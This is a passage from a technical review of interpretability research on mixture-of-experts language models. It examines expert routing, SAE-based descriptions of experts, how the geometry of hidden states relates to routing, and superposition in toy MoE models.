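RouterInterp did better than earlier methods in both models:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert ran | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Lookup of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Short label based on the expert's largest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The short labels come from the method in *The Expert Strikes Back*. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than token lookup. The abstract on the ICML website gives 77% over prior methods, apparently because Lasy and colleagues revised the result later.

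Token lookup is a weak baseline, however. It ranks tokens by raw frequency, so the lists for most experts probably contain the same commas and function words, and almost any passage would match. Its score on gpt-oss-20b is barely above the score for always predicting yes. In a separate test on individual tokens in one OLMoE layer, Lasy and colleagues found that token counts predicted routing with an F1 of 0.564, compared with 0.740 for a classifier that used SAE latents. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.296 and 0.730. Token identity therefore explains much more of the routing in OLMoE than the lookup score of 0.342 suggests.

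A better guide to what the latents contribute comes from giving the explainer other kinds of evidence. These results are averages for gpt-oss-20b:

| What the explainer reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.417 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.417 |
| Passages grouped by SAE latent | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.495 |

Descriptions based on token pairs tended to be too narrow, and those based on whole passages too broad. Grouping by latent raised F1 by 18% over either. The hypothesis predicts this improvement, because a description of an expert with many unrelated topics has to list them, and examples ranked along a single scale tend to leave some out.

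The gain could also come from showing the explainer a more varied set of examples. Grouping passages by some other measure of similarity, without an SAE, would test this. The descriptions alone are poor evidence that experts are polysemantic, because the explainer starts from 45 separate groups of examples and the scorer's instructions allow a description to contain many unrelated patterns joined by "or". Even a fairly coherent expert would likely get a list of several topics, so the improvement in prediction is more informative than the form of the descriptions.

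RouterInterp can only use what the SAEs capture. In gpt-oss-20b, the SAEs' error was highest in layer 16, where those with 128 active latents per token failed to reconstruct 19% of the variance in the hidden states. A classifier that used those latents predicted routing with an F1 of only 0.44 in that layer, compared with 0.79 in layer 20. Layer 16 was also the only one of five layers where an equally sparse selection of raw hidden-state entries predicted routing better than the latents did.

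The written descriptions did not follow this pattern. They scored 0.516 in layer 16, one of the higher values for the model. Lasy and colleagues suggest that writing and scoring the descriptions may hide the effect of SAE quality. They attribute OLMoE's better scores partly to better SAEs, and also suggest that its routing is simpler. Simpler routing seems the more likely reason, because the SAE for OLMoE's layer 15 left 0.218 of the variance unexplained, more than the layer-16 SAE above, yet RouterInterp scored at least 0.58 in every OLMoE layer tested.

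### Why the same kind of label scores 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

Most labels in *The Expert Strikes Back* had F1 scores above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method and got average F1 scores of 0.383 and 0.305. The tests differ in several ways, so the results don't contradict each other.

The largest difference that can be calculated exactly is in the share of positive cases. If a fraction $p$ of the passages are positive, always answering yes has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

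$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

The original test used 10 positive and 10 negative passages, which gives $1/1.5 = 0.67$. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the result is $0.3/1.15 = 0.26$.

The share of positives also affects the scores of good labels. Suppose a scorer using a good label accepts 80% of positive passages and wrongly accepts 20% of negative ones. In the balanced test it accepts 8 positives and 2 negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. In the other test it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, so precision falls to 0.41 and F1 to 0.55, although the label and the scorer are the same.

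The two studies also chose their positive passages differently. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on passages from the same top 40 that supplied the examples used to write it. Lasy and colleagues used passages in which the expert ran at all, most of which would be far from its peak. If the label in the example above fit only half of these passages, F1 would fall further, to 0.38. That happens to match the score on gpt-oss-20b, but the true error rates may be different.

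The scorers also had different instructions. The original scorer accepted a passage if the highlighted tokens fit the label and rejected it if they clearly did not. The later scorer had to find a specific match in context and was warned against false positives. Lasy and colleagues also used different language models.

The high and low scores therefore show that a short label often fits an expert's largest outputs but often fails to cover the rest. For 19% of OLMoE experts, the short labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. This pattern would appear if experts had several unrelated topics and the labels described only the most prominent. It would also appear if an expert did one job but its clearest examples were unusual, as with the OLMoE expert for verbs in general that got a label about achievement.

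### What a score near 0.5 leaves unexplained

With the average precision and recall for gpt-oss-20b, a description would match 9.6 of the 15 passages in which the expert ran and 10.8 of the 85 in which it did not. So it would miss about a third of the expert's passages, and more than half of its matches would be wrong.

Some of the shortfall may come from topics that the description omits. Scores were still rising slowly at 45 latents per expert. Going from 25 to 45 latents raised the score by about 0.03 and made descriptions about 90 tokens longer.

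Another part may be impossible to describe one expert at a time. The same content can raise an expert's score by the same amount in two passages and still lead to different routing, because another expert scored higher in one of them. The SAEs also read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the latents lack whatever attention adds.

Vague wording probably causes some of the false matches. The description of expert 2 includes code, mathematics, science, law and medicine, along with their punctuation, which together make up much of the test text. Scoring each expert with a description written for a different expert would show how much of the 0.49 comes from clauses that fit almost any text.

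The score is also for passages rather than tokens. Lasy and colleagues chose 15% positives to approximate the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives, but an expert that receives 12.5% of tokens will run somewhere in most passages. If each token were routed independently, the expert would have only a 1.4% chance ($0.875^{32}$) of never running in a 32-token passage. Real routing is less independent, so passages in which the expert never runs are more common than that, but probably still unusual. Telling them apart from other passages may be easier than predicting which tokens within a passage go to the expert.

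Even so, the descriptions contain information about routing. They support the claim that a list of several contexts describes a typical expert better than a single label does, but not the stronger claim that such a list is close to complete.

Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reports of experts for Spanish, code or refusing unsafe requests. They argue that these results show that an expert takes part in some kind of work, not that it does nothing else. This is a fair reading of the evidence on domains, since an expert can run for every token of a rare domain and still receive mostly other text. Experts can still lean towards a domain, however, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found many that do. The study identified neurons that were important for only one of nine kinds of text, such as medicine or code. In most models, between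 72% and 83% of a given kind's neurons were in the 13–18% of experts where that kind was over-represented. The router also favoured those experts for the same kind of text. Part of this link is automatic, since neurons count as more important when their expert runs more often, but a weaker link remained after correcting for this.

### Similar inputs or similar processing

The evidence so far shows which tokens each expert receives, but not why those tokens go to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues distinguish input similarity, where tokens share an expert because they have similar content, from functional similarity, where they share it because they need similar processing. They suggest functional similarity may be the more useful idea, but leave testing it to future work.

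Their suggestion combines two possibilities that lead to different predictions. Inputs that look unrelated might need the same operation. The expert would then perform one function, and describing it by its inputs would make it look less specialised than it is. Alternatively, the inputs might need different operations, which one expert can perform because the inputs rarely occur together. Only the second possibility follows from the interference argument.

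One expert whose label failed in *The Expert Strikes Back* seems to perform a single operation. Expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE was labelled as completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 example passages contained "i.e.". It also responded to "An" and promoted "swers", to "j" and promoted "ungle", and to the drive letter in a file path and promoted a colon. These inputs are unrelated by subject, but in each case the expert supplies what follows an opening letter or two. Expert 2 of gpt-oss-20b may be partly similar, since "bruis", "abras" and "haemat" are all fragments that need an ending, but this doesn't explain its whole words for electronic components.

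Other evidence suggests that an expert performs separate operations for different kinds of text. For each kind, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* selected the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. An expert that serves several domains therefore seems to use partly different neurons for each. Those neurons could each respond to a single concept even if the expert as a whole does not. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues from toy models that an expert with enough capacity can store its assigned features without superposition. Different neurons could still produce similar outputs, so the neuron evidence is only suggestive.

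Sending tokens to the wrong experts is a more direct way to find out what the experts do. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, raised the router scores of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses for colons in clock times when the model was processing colons that introduce a type in Python code. The share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they promoted random experts. The clock-time experts evidently made the model more likely to produce digits even when the input was code, which should not happen if an expert's operation depends entirely on the kind of input.

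However, the intervention was strong. Athmaram and colleagues changed one expert in each of 32 layers, and their method typically gave the promoted expert a routing weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what any single expert does under normal conditions. The results for topics were also less clear. Promoting the experts chosen for nature words made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. Those experts may have several functions, or the method may have chosen the wrong experts for nature.

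*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* also describes single experts as polysemantic. It reports that the part of the hidden state that the router uses groups tokens by "semantic function". Groups based on that part had 4.3 different tokens in every ten samples, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the part that the router does not use. This does not clearly support functional similarity, because the tokens in typical groups share a meaning, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, or the names of brands. Lasy and colleagues would count that as input similarity, and the study did not compare what the experts did with the tokens.

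To tell whether an expert performs one operation or several, researchers would need to compare its outputs across unrelated kinds of input. A tool from *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) could help. Bistras and Johnson trained a separate small dictionary, like that of an SAE, on the outputs of each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 39% when the pairing of dictionaries and experts changed from one text to the next. Some of that advantage is automatic, because each expert can only write to a quarter of the hidden state's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not yet checked whether people can interpret the dictionary entries. If they can, an expert that performs one operation should use the same few entries for bruises and resistors, while an expert that performs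 several should use different ones.

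## The view that routing follows the geometry of hidden states

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that tokens share an expert because they have similar hidden states, to which a linear router gives similar scores. This would explain why one expert can receive tokens related to both injuries and electronic components, which is puzzling if experts specialise in subjects or tasks. On this view, specialisation is a property of the model's representations rather than its routing, and it may not correspond to anything a person can name.

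### What a linear router guarantees

Wang and colleagues state the argument as an upper limit on how much two tokens' scores can differ. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the tokens' hidden states and $W_r$ the router. In a large sample of tokens, some directions account for most of the hidden states' squared length. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector along those main directions, so that $I - \Pi$ keeps the rest. Their Proposition 1 is

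$$\|W_r x_i - W_r x_j\| \;\le\; \|W_r \Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| \;+\; \|W_r(I-\Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a difference. The last term accounts for the remaining directions. The proof splits $x_i - x_j$ into these two parts and adds their lengths. It doesn't depend on training or language, so the proposition also holds for a router with random weights.

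In a simple example, a router selects one of two experts to run, and each hidden state has two entries. Expert 1's score is the first entry, and expert 2's score is the negative of that entry.

| Token | Hidden state | Scores | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, −2 | 1 |
| B | (1.9, 1) | 1.9, −1.9 | 1 |
| C | (2, −5) | 2, −2 | 1 |
| D | (0.05, 1) | 0.05, −0.05 | 1 |
| E | (−0.05, 1) | −0.05, 0.05 | 2 |

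This router can stretch a difference by at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If $\Pi$ keeps both directions, the last term is zero, and the limit for A and B is $1.41 \times 0.1 = 0.141$. Each of their two scores differs by 0.1, so the actual distance is also 0.141.

In real models the limit is much looser. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, actual differences in scores were far below it. But when Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layers of five models, tokens with similar hidden states still generally had similar scores.

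They also compared whole texts, 100 from the general web and 100 mathematical, and again found that those with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Pairs from the same collection had more similar hidden states than pairs from different collections. This gives a simple explanation for the domain patterns that Muennighoff and colleagues saw in OLMoE. Text from different domains occupies different regions of hidden-state space, so it tends to go to different experts.

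### From similar scores to the same experts

According to the abstract, similarity of hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert usage. The example shows two problems with this claim. Tokens D and E are as close together as A and B but go to different experts, and tokens A and C have identical scores even though they are far apart.

Whether a small change alters the selection of experts depends on how close the scores were. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selected experts stay the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest scores. Token A has a gap of 4, so each of its scores can move by almost 2. Token D has a gap of 0.1, so its scores must move by less than 0.05 for the guarantee to hold. Going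 from D to E moves each score by 0.1, which exceeds that limit.

Near-ties are common in practice. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then processed the same text with a second program that runs the same model but rounds numbers slightly differently. About 10% of routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

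Still, these flips affect only a small share of selections. The average token had different experts in about six of the 48 layers. If one of the eight selected experts changed in each of those layers, the flips affected $6/384$ selections, or 1.6%. Descriptions of experts can't predict flips caused by rounding, but the flips are too rare to explain why existing descriptions miss so many tokens.

A more basic problem with the claim that similarity is necessary is that distant hidden states sometimes had similar scores in the same comparison of token pairs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This happens because a router responds to very few directions. Only differences between scores affect the selection, so a router with $N$ experts can use at most $N-1$ directions. In gpt-oss-20b, that is 31 directions out of 2,880. Two hidden states can differ by any amount in the other 2,849 and still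 go to the same experts.

Routers also use directions other than the main ones in the hidden state. Labzin and colleagues tried to recover expert selections in four small MoE models from two equal-sized sets of directions. They recovered about 99% or more of the selected experts from the router's own directions, and between 41% and 80% from the main directions of the hidden state.

The top-ranked expert seems to depend more on the large parts of the hidden state than the lower-ranked experts do. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* found that the 2% of hidden-state entries with the largest average values predicted the top-ranked expert 31–78% of the time, compared with 1–6% for random entries. Wang and colleagues kept 1,200 of 2,048 main directions and found that the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens had a different expert in sixth place. Some of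 those changes may only be swaps in rank, but the last term in Proposition 1, which Wang and colleagues treat as negligible, can still affect which experts run.

### Three results against easy interpretation

Wang and colleagues accept that routing differs between broad domains, but argue that the patterns become hard to interpret on closer inspection, and give three cases.

They took 60 models' solutions to 30 questions from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. The sets for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by only about 60%, measured by Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different questions, and far higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same question.

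The meaning of the 60% figure depends on the size of the sets. If each set holds a fraction $f$ of a layer's experts, two random sets have a Jaccard similarity of about $f/(2-f)$, which is 33% when the sets hold half the experts and 60% when they hold three quarters. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and it suggests that who wrote a solution affects which experts are used about as much as which question it answers. This is evidence against experts for particular mathematical problems, but not against experts for notation, phrasing or mathematics in general. A person could also describe differences in writing style, so experts that respond to them could still be interpretable.

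**Prompts and replies.** The second case used Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, and pairs of related prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During the replies, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, with no indication in the prompts of which would happen.

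Matched prompts probably share most of their words, so similar routing is unsurprising. A reply in equations and a reply in plain prose share few words, so different routing is expected under any of the views covered so far. The result mainly shows that a study that records routing only on prompts can miss differences that appear in the replies.

Wang and colleagues found that two unrelated texts used almost the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. One was a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult exam questions, and the other was a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose substantially when they included the model's replies, so the removed experts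 did matter once the model was writing.

Much of this similarity seems to come from the chat template, the fixed markup placed around messages to the model. The similarity fell when the researchers removed the template, and an instruction-tuned version of ERNIE-4.5 that answers without first writing out its reasoning showed no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that gpt-oss-20b opens its replies in much the same way whatever the prompt, and that its last layers already represent this opening while it processes the prompt.

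That explanation fits the end of a prompt better than the rest of it, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last position, while the usage figures cover all 2,500 tokens of the Wimbledon passage. Another possible explanation is that chat training often scores a model only on its replies, which would leave the last layers with little to do at earlier positions. Either way, the result covers only the final layers of one model in one format. It also adds to the doubts about the Standing Committee, which Yan Wang and colleagues measured at the last token of exam questions.

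### How routers and representations shape each other

If specialisation comes from the representations, a model shouldn't need a learned router. *Self-Routing* tested this in a 12-layer model that ran two of eight experts per token. One version used a router with frozen random weights, and another used eight entries of the hidden state directly as the routing scores.

| How the model scores experts | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText |
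|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Frozen random router | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Entries of the hidden state | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| New random scores every time | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No experts | 31.6 | 33.6 |

The learned router had almost no advantage over the frozen one. A router that ignored the hidden state did worse than a model with no experts. These results support Wang and colleagues on the point that a useful division of tokens doesn't require a trained router.

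But the frozen router was in place throughout training, so the rest of the model could learn to arrange its hidden states to suit it. In the version that used eight entries of the hidden state as scores, tokens grouped more clearly by expert in those entries than in randomly chosen others. The routing had therefore changed the geometry that was supposed to explain it, so the claim that specialisation belongs to the representations and not to the routing architecture is too strong.

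This view may be more accurate at the very start of training. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that a random router spreads tokens across the experts when the tokens' hidden states are diverse and concentrates them on a few experts when the hidden states are similar.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, argue that the experts and the router also adapt to each other. Expert $i$'s score is $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its row of the router. A neuron inside the expert starts from a similar product, $u \cdot x$, where $u$ holds the neuron's input weights. When the expert processes a token, plain gradient descent changes both vectors by a multiple of that token's hidden state:

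$$\Delta w_i = a\,x, \qquad \Delta u = b\,x.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on how the score and the neuron affected the prediction. Over training, both vectors become weighted sums of the hidden states of tokens the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

A router's row and a neuron's weight vector can point in different directions even when both are built from multiples of the same hidden states. Suppose an expert processes two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both vectors start at zero. If the router's multiples are 0.5 and 0.1, its row becomes (0.5, 0.1). If the neuron's multiples are −0.5 and −0.1, its vector becomes (−0.5, −0.1), which points the opposite way. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that alignment isn't guaranteed under AdamW, the training method they used, because it rescales each entry separately.

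Their argument also assumes that training on a token does not change the router rows of unselected experts. This is true when the softmax covers only the selected experts. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the softmax covers all 64 experts, so each token also changes the rows of unselected experts.

To look for coupling in real models, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among the selected experts, higher router scores correlated with larger values of $u \cdot x$ inside the expert. A stricter test, which compared selected with unselected experts on the same token, gave mixed results. The experts in these models multiply the outputs of two sets of input neurons, called gate and up neurons. The table shows the difference in the size of these neurons' responses between selected and unselected experts, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that selected experts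 responded more strongly.

| Model | Gate neurons | Up neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

In another experiment, Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts use the information that the router responds to. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, without changing which experts ran. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions taken from the expert's own weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison. In the remaining layer, removing it slightly improved prediction.

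This suggests that an expert also uses the part of the input that caused the token to be routed to it. However, a token is selected because it has a large component along the expert's router row, so this intervention probably removed more of the input than the comparisons did. Removing equal amounts would be a fairer test.

They also found that a balancing loss made the rows of a router more similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.57–0.63, compared with 0.13–0.32 without it. They take this as a sign that the loss erodes the differences between experts. But a component shared by all rows adds the same amount to every expert's score for a given token, so it changes neither the selection nor the softmax. Greater similarity between rows therefore does not by itself show that the router distinguishes tokens less well. Wang and colleagues argue that balancing makes routers ignore directions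 shared by all tokens, an effect best considered alongside other training choices.

### Overlap between the selected experts

The experts selected for a token all scored highly on the same hidden state, so one might expect them to handle similar inputs. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested this in six MoE models. They found the 128 directions that best captured the variation in the hidden states each expert received, then compared the distance between different experts' directions with the distance between an expert's overall directions and those of small neighbourhoods among its own tokens. The ratio of the two distances was between 0.78 and 1.06 in all 18 layers tested, so by this measure experts do not have separate regions of the hidden-state space.

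The selection was still not arbitrary, because the selected experts' directions captured more of a token's hidden state than those of other experts with a similar load. The other experts' directions left between 1% and 90% more of it uncaptured. Part of this advantage is automatic, because each expert's directions came from tokens that the router had sent to it.

Tian and colleagues then estimated how much each selected expert adds to the ones ranked above it. In all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank that they tested in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the selected expert captured more of what the higher-ranked experts had missed than the best unselected expert would have. But its lead was smaller with the higher-ranked experts that the router actually chose than with a different set. For example, the lead might be 5 percentage points with the router's choices (20% against 15%) and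 15 points with the other set (40% against 25%). They call this pattern coherent overlap, meaning that the router picks experts that suit the token and that these experts largely cover the same directions.

Adding the next lower-ranked expert improved prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, even though the experts' inputs overlapped. The other 15 comparisons were inconclusive. Experts that receive similar hidden states can still process them differently, so the geometry of their inputs is a poor guide to whether they are redundant.

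### Experts compared with clusters

If routing only followed the layout of the hidden states, an expert might be no more informative than a cluster found by k-means, a standard method that divides points into $k$ groups around their averages. Ahrac and colleagues built a router on this principle. It keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert receives and sends each token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's hidden state, after a small adjustment to balance the load.

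In a 1-billion-parameter model, this router reached a perplexity of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of balancing. The extra error was largest on rare words and on tokens near the boundary between experts. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that tracking averages is a substantial part of what learned routers do. The small gap is weak evidence for that, since a frozen random router, which doesn't track anything, also came close to a learned one in *Self-Routing*.

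*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* compares clusters based on the whole hidden state with clusters based on the router's directions. In each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, it divides hidden states into 32 clusters, matching the number of experts, and then groups the tokens that share a cluster in all of these layers. With the whole hidden state, ten samples from a group contained only 1.4 different tokens on average, so most groups were repeats of a single token. With the router's directions, they contained 4.3 different tokens, which had related meanings. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in both cases.

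The router therefore seems to rely on different similarities from those that dominate the full hidden state. The comparison is limited because these groups span nine layers and come from k-means rather than from the actual experts. It also lacks a control with an equally small set of random directions, which might also mix different tokens, although random mixing would be unlikely to produce groups with a shared meaning.

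### What is left to interpret

Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, which is also an unsolved problem in dense models. This does not follow, because describing an expert requires understanding only the directions that affect routing, which are a small part of the hidden state.

A few directions can carry many overlapping features. A router in gpt-oss-20b uses at most 31 directions, yet Lasy and colleagues needed many SAE latents per token to predict well which experts it selects. Understanding routing is therefore a smaller problem than understanding all of the hidden-state geometry, but it isn't easy.

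A geometric explanation of routing is compatible with one based on features, because features are usually directions in the same space. Suppose the hidden states for French text lie on one side of a flat boundary and those for all other text lie on the other. Then "this expert receives French" and "this expert receives hidden states on that side of the boundary" would both be true, but the first would be much more useful to a person.

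Experts could therefore be interpretable even if routing only follows the geometry of hidden states. That depends on whether the regions of hidden states that a router marks out match anything a person could name. Proposition 1 can't settle this, because it would also hold in a model where every expert had a single, obvious subject.

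## Whether sparser routing makes neurons respond to single concepts

Even if nobody can describe how a router sorts tokens, the neurons inside each expert could still be easy to interpret. A dense layer runs every neuron on every token, so a neuron reserved for one rare feature would be wasted on most tokens, and it is more efficient for several rare features to share it. An MoE layer doesn't run the neurons of unselected experts, so it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, and more of them can have a single role. Sparser routing might therefore reduce superposition.

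### Toy models with known features

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, by Marmik Chaudhari, Jeremi Nuer and Rome Thorstenson, tested this idea in models small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each representing one feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model has to compress the list and then reconstruct it. An expert with $m$ dimensions computes

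$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A router selects $k$ experts, and the output is the weighted sum of their reconstructions. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction the expert uses for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the expert represents the feature and about 0 if the expert ignores it. The feature's share of a dimension is

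$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. For three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, each has $D_i = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. The expert then stores 1.5 features per dimension, and any number above 1 means superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson gave 100 equally important features to four models with 20 dimensions in total:

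| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts that run | Share that runs | Dimensions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 100% | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% | 5 |

Superposition was highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model reconstructed its input most accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. It had the advantage of storing more features and using four or five times as many dimensions on each input.

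The three MoE models activate nearly the same share of their experts, so comparing them tests the effect of dividing a model into more and smaller experts but provides little evidence about routing sparsity.

The measurement itself may also exaggerate the trend. Features per dimension in an MoE model is defined as

$$\frac{1}{km}\sum_{e} p_e L_e,$$

where $L_e$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions in expert $e$. Dividing by $k$ is correct if $p_e$ is the probability that the expert runs, because those probabilities add up to $k$. But the paper also describes $p_e$ as the average renormalised routing weight, and those weights add up to 1. If the calculation used the weights, the results for the three MoE models would be too low by factors of 1, 2 and 5, which would itself produce a downward trend.

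### Equal active size and the missing phase changes

In other experiments, the researchers gave the dense and mixture-of-experts models the same number of active dimensions per input. The models had two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert, and only one expert ran on each input. As the researchers varied the importance and sparsity of one feature, the dense models switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues had found the same abrupt switches, which they called phase changes.

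With two or three experts, the boundaries became gradual or disappeared, and at least one expert usually represented the feature more cleanly than the dense model. At intermediate sparsity, some models showed an irregular mix of all three outcomes. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson see this as a sign that MoE models represent features differently. Unstable training could also have blurred the boundaries, since they report that results varied more as the number of experts increased, even though they kept the best of ten training runs for each setting.

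Adding experts also gave these models more dimensions for representing features. Three experts with two dimensions each have six dimensions for three features, so a drop in superposition is unsurprising. Neither set of experiments varied routing sparsity alone. A cleaner test would keep the number and size of the experts fixed and change only $k$.

The paper also describes a model that would need no superposition. If no more than $a$ features are ever active together, the model could have a separate expert, with at least $a$ dimensions, for every possible set of $a$ features. Routing could therefore replace superposition in principle, but 100 features with up to five active at once would require 75,287,520 experts, which is impractical.

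### How the starting weights affect specialisation

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson call an expert specialised if it represents certain features with little superposition and receives the inputs in which those features are active alone. To see whether this depends on the router's initial weights, they trained 100 models from ordinary random weights and 100 from a router that initially assigned each expert its own set of features. Each model had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each, and ran one expert per input.

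| | Random start | Assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with no cleanly represented feature | 46% | 34% |
| Average number of clean features per expert | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Use of an expert when its one clean feature is active alone | 67% | 100% |

The average expert ran on about 10% of inputs, so experts tended to receive the features they represented cleanly, though the assigned start partly built in this link. Clean representation was also rare, since a model with ten experts had about 7 or 10 clean features in total, although it had 100 dimensions for its 100 features.

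The importance of features also affected how cleanly they were represented. In a smaller model with 20 features, the expert that started with the five most important ones represented four of them cleanly, while the experts that started with less important features represented none cleanly. When all features were equally important, every expert stored its features in superposition. Routing therefore influences which features are represented cleanly, but it does not ensure that most of them are.

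### Why the toy results are not about neurons

The toy study calls a feature "monosemantic" if it overlaps little with other features, even if no neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose an expert with two neurons stores two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but each feature affects both neurons.

Nothing in these models favours lining features up with individual neurons, either. If $R$ is any rotation, replacing $W$ with $RW$ changes the hidden neurons but leaves the reconstruction the same, because $(RW)^\top RW = W^\top W$. Experts in real language models, however, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output. Their features may therefore line up with neurons, but only tests on real models can show whether they do.

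### Probing single neurons in real models

*The Expert Strikes Back* reports such a test. Before labelling whole experts in natural language, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a token has some property, such as being a verb. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons. Let $q$ be that number, since $k$ already stands for the number of experts that run.

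For each neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$, the method calculates

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|.$$

It keeps the $q$ neurons with the largest differences and trains a logistic regression on them.

Suppose half the tokens in a test are verbs, and a polysemantic neuron is active on every verb and on 40% of other tokens. Used alone to detect verbs, it has an F1 of 0.83. If a second neuron is also active on every verb and on an unrelated 40% of other tokens, requiring both to be active raises F1 to 0.93. Gurnee and colleagues found that combining neurons helped in a similar way in a dense model. Three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many other things, but their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. A neuron active on every verb and nothing else would have an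 F1 of 1 alone. High accuracy with one neuron ($q = 1$) and little gain from adding more therefore suggests that the neuron is monosemantic.

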